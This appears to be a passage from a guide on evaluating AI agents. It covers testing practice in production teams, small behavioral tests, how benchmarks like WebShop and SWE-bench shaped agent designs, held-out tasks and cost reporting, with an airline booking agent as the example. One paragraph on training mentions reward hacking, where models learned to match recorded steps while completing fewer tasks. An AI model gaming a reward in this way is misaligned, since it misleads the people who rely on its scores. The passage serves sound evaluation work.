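Many teams with agents in use do not test in stages like this. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports on interviews with 20 teams, 14 with agents in full use and 6 with pilots. Fifteen of the teams (75%) relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead of a benchmark set. Of the other five, one built a benchmark from scratch with experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

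The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analyzed the answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used fixed rules.

Teams without a benchmark gave practical reasons. In regulated fields, experts had to create the data, which could take months. One company's product differed so much between clients that a shared test made little sense. A mistake by an agent used in insurance might show up long afterwards, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

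The study took place between April and November 2025, so it may not describe current practice. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could refuse to take part. The researchers therefore advise against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. The main results also leave out agents that never reached users, so we can't tell from them whether the 15 teams were right to do without a benchmark.

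Human checking was practical for many of these agents because 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. An airline agent that changes bookings by itself doesn't have this protection. The airline could start as some of the interviewed teams did, by having the agent propose each change and staff approve it. Their review would protect customers and let the airline measure how often staff disagree with the agent.

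An A/B test needs many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 76% to 80%, the airline would need about 1,700 conversations with each version and a reliable way to tell which conversations succeeded. A/B tests are therefore better for confirming a choice between two versions than for choosing among ten.

Cursor combines offline tests with live experiments, according to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. The company builds test tasks from its engineers' real sessions by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it, and replaces the tasks every few months. It also runs controlled experiments with users, which catch changes that score well with the grader but make the product feel worse. In one experiment, Cursor removed the agent's semantic search tool and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases.

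### Small behavioral tests

A drop in the airline's score from 76% to 72% doesn't show what changed. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends adding small tests that each check one behavior. In one example, a tester asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the agent passes if it searches the web, regardless of its answer. Other tests check whether a coding agent verifies its work before finishing, or asks for clarification when a request is unclear.

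For the airline, a test could start just after the customer agrees to a change and check whether the agent reopens the booking before reporting success. This takes only a few steps. Passing shows that the agent reopens the booking, but not that it would notice a wrong flight there. Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, therefore recommend running these tests alongside full tasks.

They also advise against blocking a software change because of one failed run. Suppose the airline has 40 such tests, and a healthy agent passes each one 95% of the time. If the airline runs each test once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If it instead runs each test 20 times and investigates any with fewer than 16 passes, a healthy agent sets off a false alarm in only about 10% of full rounds of all 40 tests. The airline would still catch a behavior whose pass rate has dropped to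 70% about 76% of the time.

An agent can also do something too often. Anthropic found that its tests of web search had to include questions the model should answer without searching. Similarly, the airline should check that its agent asks for confirmation before changing a booking but not before looking one up.

Failures in use are the best source of new tests. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how the software company Zapier turns feedback on its agents into repeatable tests. For example, if a customer complains that the airline's agent moved the wrong one of two bookings, that case can become a test.

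1. Read the log and find the first wrong step. Perhaps the agent never asked which booking the customer meant.
2. Recreate the situation in the sandbox with invented names, and run the current agent several times to confirm that it still fails.
3. Write a small test for the missing question and a full task that checks the final bookings. Add a case in which the customer has only one booking and the agent shouldn't ask.
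4. Fix the agent, then run the new tests and all the old ones.
5. Keep the new tests after the agent passes them, because a later change could bring the mistake back.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Customers don't complain about mistakes they don't notice, so the airline should also read a random sample of conversations. It should keep the tests built from failures separate from the tasks it uses to estimate its success rate, because past failures don't represent ordinary requests.

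## How early evaluation choices shape later agents

Once the airline has a test, its developers will run it after every change to the agent and keep the changes that raise the score. After a year of this, the agent will suit the test, whether or not it suits the customers. The same can happen to a whole field when many teams work on one public benchmark:

1. The builders of a test decide what the agent sees, which actions it can take, when a run ends and what earns credit.
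2. Developers try many prompts, tools and settings, and keep the ones that score well under those rules.
3. Researchers and companies train models on similar tasks, sometimes in the same environment. Li and colleagues define agent environments as systems for both evaluating and training agents, because a grader that scores a run automatically can also supply the reward in training. The risk is that the model learns to earn the reward and nothing more, as when some GUI-Libra models matched more recorded steps in training but completed fewer tasks.
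4. The builders of later tests copy the format, since existing agents can then run on the new test with little extra work.

The fact that an agent design appeared after a test doesn't prove that the test influenced it. Better evidence of influence is a paper whose authors developed the design on that test, a later prompt that repeats the test's format, or an experiment in which changing the format changes which design performs best.

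### WebShop and ReAct

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowd workers. The agent has two kinds of action, typing a search and choosing a button. Human shoppers saw normal web pages, while the models read a stripped-down text version. A run ends when the agent clicks "Buy", and the reward is

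*r* = *type match* × (*matched attributes* + *matched options* + *price within limit*) / (*requested attributes* + *requested options* + 1)

The price term is 1 if the product is within the customer's price limit and 0 if it isn't, and the type match lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. Suppose a customer wants waterproof shoes with soft soles, in black and blue, for under $90. This request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so an agent that buys the right shoes in the wrong color gets a reward of 3/4. It gets the same reward for a pair at $89 as for an equally suitable pair at $40, so a developer who tunes an agent to this reward has no reason to make the agent look for lower prices.

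Partial credit also makes weak agents look better. A simple rule that searched for the customer's exact words and bought the first result scored 45.6 out of 100 but fully met only 9.6% of requests. The best trained agent scored 62.4 and fully met 28.7%.

Three months later, two of WebShop's authors, Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, used it to test a new agent design. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model write out its reasoning between actions. If *A* is the set of actions that an agent can normally take, ReAct enlarges it to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. A piece of text from *L*, called a thought, has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only joins the context *c*ₜ, the agent's record of the run so far:

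*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *thought*)

The model can then use its own plan or correction when it chooses the next action.

With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat agents trained on thousands of tasks by 10 percentage points on WebShop and by 34 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The other half of the paper's tests covered question answering and fact checking with a Wikipedia search tool. On question answering, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions.

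The paper also describes how the tests influenced the design. For question answering and fact checking, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before each action. ALFWorld and WebShop tasks can take many more actions, so they let the model decide when to write a thought.

Researchers still use these formats. The WebShop prompt in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) offers the same search and click actions and has the agent write a "Thought" followed by an "Action". *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) tells its ALFWorld agent to follow ReAct. *R³L* (2026) trains models on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and 4,096 WebShop tasks, then tests them on other tasks from the same environments. A good score shows that the model learned more than the individual training tasks, but not that it can shop on a site with different buttons.

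The influence on research agents is therefore well documented, but the link to today's commercial agents is weaker. Commercial agents also alternate between reasoning and tool calls, but the basic loop of observing and acting is much older than language models, and developers could have added reasoning to it without WebShop. Yao and Narasimhan helped build both SWE-bench and τ-bench, which may also explain some of the resemblance between tests.

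### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

SWE-bench, from 2023, gives an agent a code repository and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Unlike WebShop, SWE-bench doesn't dictate the agent's individual actions. But to earn any credit, an agent has to find the right place in a large codebase and edit it without breaking anything else, so developers worked on those skills.

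SWE-agent, released in 2024, gave models special commands for finding, viewing and editing code. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that redesigning the interface can substantially raise a model's SWE-bench score without changing the model. The benchmark's influence on the agent is clear because the developers designed the interface for this kind of task and measured its effect on SWE-bench.

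Harnesses designed for one benchmark still had an advantage in 2025. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), SWE-agent beat the general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, a harness made for the benchmark won 9 of 12. These results don't prove overfitting (improvements that work only on the test), since good editing commands should help with any bug. A similar gap on the leaderboard's airline tasks disappeared when Liu graded the missing runs.

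Simpler agents followed, such as mini-SWE-agent, a harness from the same project that replaces the special commands with an ordinary command line. Leading models still did well on *SWE-Serve* when using it.

One explanation is that models no longer need the special commands because they have practiced on repository tasks. Guo and colleagues describe a general shift in which developers train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors instead of building these abilities into the harness. But the order of events alone can't show that SWE-bench caused this shift, because better models might need less help anyway. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on repository tasks, and compare how much SWE-agent's commands help each.

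### Simple baselines against complex agents

A test that counts only accuracy can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation for an agent's success. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, examined three agents with high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, called Reflexion, LDB and LATS, used elaborate methods such as reflecting on mistakes and exploring several lines of code. The team compared them with three simple strategies:

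- **Retry:** run the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests.
- **Warming:** do the same, but raise the temperature with each attempt so that the answers vary more.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best complex agent, yet Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Many researchers had credited reflection and planning for gains that repeated attempts could explain. The benchmark made this mistake easy because it supplied example tests that any agent could retry against and did not penalize agents for spending more.

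When the team did take cost into account, they searched for prompts and settings that used fewer tokens while keeping accuracy high on a question-answering test. Running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy.

A test's format can also distort cost comparisons. NovelQA asks all its questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the whole book with a system that retrieves only the relevant passages, and found them about equally accurate. In NovelQA's format, retrieval costs half as much. When readers ask one question at a time, as they normally do, it costs less than a twentieth as much, because the whole-book model has to process the book again for every question. A developer who relied on NovelQA would underestimate retrieval's cost advantage about tenfold.

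### Missing held-out tests

WebArena had no held-out tasks, which are tasks that developers can't see or tune to. In 2024, an agent called STeP led the benchmark's leaderboard with 35.8%, over 10 points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, STeP opened a user's profile on WebArena's copy of a discussion forum by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This would stop working if the forum changed its address format.

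Kapoor and colleagues consider this design sensible for STeP, which was meant to handle tasks known in advance. It would be a mistake, though, to expect the same 35.8% success rate on other websites.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue that the wider the range of work an agent is meant for, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the public ones. The journal version of their paper (2025) extended their survey from 17 benchmarks to 33. The last two columns show how many had suitable held-out tests.

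| What the agent should handle | What to hold back | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples under different conditions | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
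| Total | | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

The counts are generous, because a benchmark qualified even if its builders had only announced plans for a suitable held-out set.

### What has changed since 2024

The conclusion about planning and reflection is now narrower. The 2025 version adds that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o equipped with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the compute each used. The HumanEval result therefore shows only that elaborate harnesses added little to older models on short problems. Kapoor and colleagues had already allowed that planning might help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

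Public leaderboards have also begun to report costs. HAL does, although some of its figures are wrong. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that the OpenHands Index records the cost of running recent models on five software benchmarks, and that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at about $800, and notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard gives less cost detail.

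HAL also supplies much of the standard software that the 2024 paper called for. Progress on held-out tests is less evident. The share of surveyed benchmarks with a suitable held-out set was 29% in the first version of the survey and 24% in the second, though the second covered more benchmarks.

### Adding tools to a working agent

The most direct way to find out whether an agent depends on its test conditions is to change the conditions and keep the tasks the same. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) does this by gradually adding to what an agent can use. Its 802 tasks come from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym, which simulates office systems, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers many kinds of software.

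The researchers ranked the tools by how many tasks needed them and released the most commonly needed ones first. Each task entered the test at the first stage where all its tools were available. Tasks did not change after they entered, and the model and its instructions stayed the same throughout, so a drop in the success rate on old tasks comes from either the added tools or chance. The researchers repeated this with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up, and with specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate to.

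GPT-5 in a ReAct harness succeeded on more office tasks overall when it had more tools. Its success rate across 454 tasks was 26.0% with only the tools listed for each task and 30.2% with the growing catalog. Token use rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million.

But agents also lost some of their success on earlier tasks as the catalog grew. The largest relative losses in the paper's summary were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. A relative loss of 5.3% would lower a 30% success rate only to 28.4%. The 34.7% loss is less striking than it looks, because it comes from Codex, which passed only about 4% of the 63 tasks, or two or three per run. The paper's opening figure gives larger losses of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

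Ke and colleagues examined lead agents' failures on office tasks they had previously solved. The agents had usually stopped calling specialists that had been useful before. Less often, the new specialists had distracted them. For the airline, adding a tool for hotel bookings could break a flight change that used to work, so the old tests need rerunning even when nobody has touched the flight tools.

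### Tuning, unfamiliar harnesses and memorized tasks

The same study let agents learn from practice tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, two methods that automatically rewrote the agent's prompt or code preserved its success on earlier tasks but did 28.5% and 11.1% worse, in relative terms, on newly introduced ones. Ke and colleagues suggest that the agents may have become too specialized to the tasks they practiced on. Practice helped more on the office tasks, where an agent that stored lessons from earlier runs raised its success rate on unseen tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%.

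Models also differ in how readily they use the features of a harness. When agents received only the skills relevant to each task, Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82% of them and Claude Code used 15%, while systems with GPT-5 used almost none. Automatic tuning raised GPT-5's share to 31%, so at least part of the difference is learnable. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues recommend training models to work in many harnesses, with training that covers writing valid actions, using feedback, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

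A model may also remember a benchmark's answers. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, so the fixes can end up in training data. Restrictions like the ones Cursor used on SWE-bench Pro stop agents from looking up a fix during a run, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

To check for memorization, a tester can compare a model's score on old bugs with its score on similar bugs reported after its training data ends. A lower score on the new bugs could also mean those bugs are harder, so the tester should also run an older model that could not have seen either set. If only the newer model does worse on the new bugs, memorization is the likelier explanation. Even without memorization, SWE-bench Verified is a poor way to rank the leading agents, given Hu's results.

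### The case for shared tests

Developers still have good reason to use popular benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues credit shared tests with much of the progress in machine learning over the past half century, because they let teams compare ideas on equal terms. Without WebShop and ALFWorld, it would have been much harder to show that ReAct's thoughts helped.

Gains on a test often carry over to other work. Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in WebShop on amazon.com and ebay.com, where they performed about as well as in the simulated shop and did better than a rule of buying the first search result. The agents still needed software to convert the real pages into WebShop's simple format, so they did not have to read pages in an unfamiliar format.

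Whether a benchmark gain carries over to new tasks depends on what produced it. Better search queries should help in any online shop, while a rule about the web addresses in WebArena helps only on sites with the same addresses. Researchers can't distinguish these gains by the benchmark score and need new tasks to do so. They can therefore share most of a test and hold back part of it for this purpose.

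### Choices that are costly to reverse

The airline can regrade old runs under a new grading rule if the logs contain enough information. But if it changes what the agent can see or do, it has to run every agent again, because the old logs don't show what an agent would have done under different conditions. Decisions about what the agent can see and do therefore need the most care at the start.

| Choice | Problem later on | How to keep it open |
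|---|---|---|
| Action format | Prompts, agents and graders all depend on one way of writing an action | Define each action by its effect, and use a small adapter to translate it for each harness |
| Observations | The simplified view leaves out something that a better agent could use | Save the full page or database response and generate simpler views from it |
| Ending rule | The grader skips runs that finish in an unexpected way | Grade the final state however the run ends, and record why it ended |
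| Resource budget | Nobody knows what a stopped agent would have done with more time | Set a high limit and save the state at several points, so that testers can work out scores for lower limits |
| Log format | Testers can't answer new questions about old runs | Save the exact text that the model received and wrote, every executed action, and token counts |
| Versioning | Old and new scores are not comparable | Number the tasks, environment and grader separately, and keep old versions in working order |

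WebShop set a good example for observations by producing both its normal pages and its simplified text from the same state. HAL set a good example for agent design by requiring only one short function from each agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that many older test scripts worked with only one kind of agent. Developers therefore wrote their own versions, some of which marked wrong answers as correct.

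Conflicting instructions about how to finish a task can also distort a score. AssistantBench, a web research test, tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but one harness in HAL told them to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as wrong.

Logs should separate what the model proposed from what the harness executed, since a harness may block or change an action. They should also record both dollar costs and input and output token counts, so that anyone can recalculate the cost of an old result at current prices. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release.

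When a new version of a test is unavoidable, the airline should run several agents on both versions, as Buchanan and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Task order can affect an agent's results, and this is easy to overlook. WebArena includes a copy of a forum that limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail them. Running the tasks in a different order, or resetting the forum between them, would expose the problem.

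### Holding back tasks and harnesses

The airline should decide what to hold back before anyone starts tuning the agent.

1. Match the held-back tasks to the claim. If the agent only needs to handle flight changes under the current policy, new requests of the same kind are enough. If the policy will change, some held-back tasks should use different fare rules. If the agent is meant to handle any customer problem, the airline should hold back whole categories, such as lost bags.
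2. Keep similar tasks together. If one version of a request is public and its near-copy is held back, the developers have already seen most of the answer.
3. Store the held-back tasks where neither developers nor agents can read them, and use them only before a release. Developers learn something from every score, so the airline should count how often it uses the set and replace some tasks over time.
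4. Hold back a harness as well. A company that trains models can keep one action format and set of tool names out of training. The airline buys its model, but it can still test the agent with renamed tools and a different layout of the database responses.

A team that holds back some tasks during tuning should compare improvements on the open and held-back tasks instead of raw scores, because the held-back tasks may be harder. Suppose several months of tuning raise the success rate from 60% to 76% on 200 open tasks and from 55% to 60% on 100 held-back ones. The improvement is 16 points on the open tasks and only 5 on the others, which suggests that much of the tuning was specific to the open tasks.

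That gap of 11 points could still be due to chance. With one run of each task before and after the tuning, if the result changed on 52 of the open tasks and 25 of the held-back ones, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±12 points. The airline should repeat the runs and look at what the developers changed. An instruction in the prompt that mentions a particular route or customer from the open tasks is a clear sign of overfitting, even when the numbers are uncertain.
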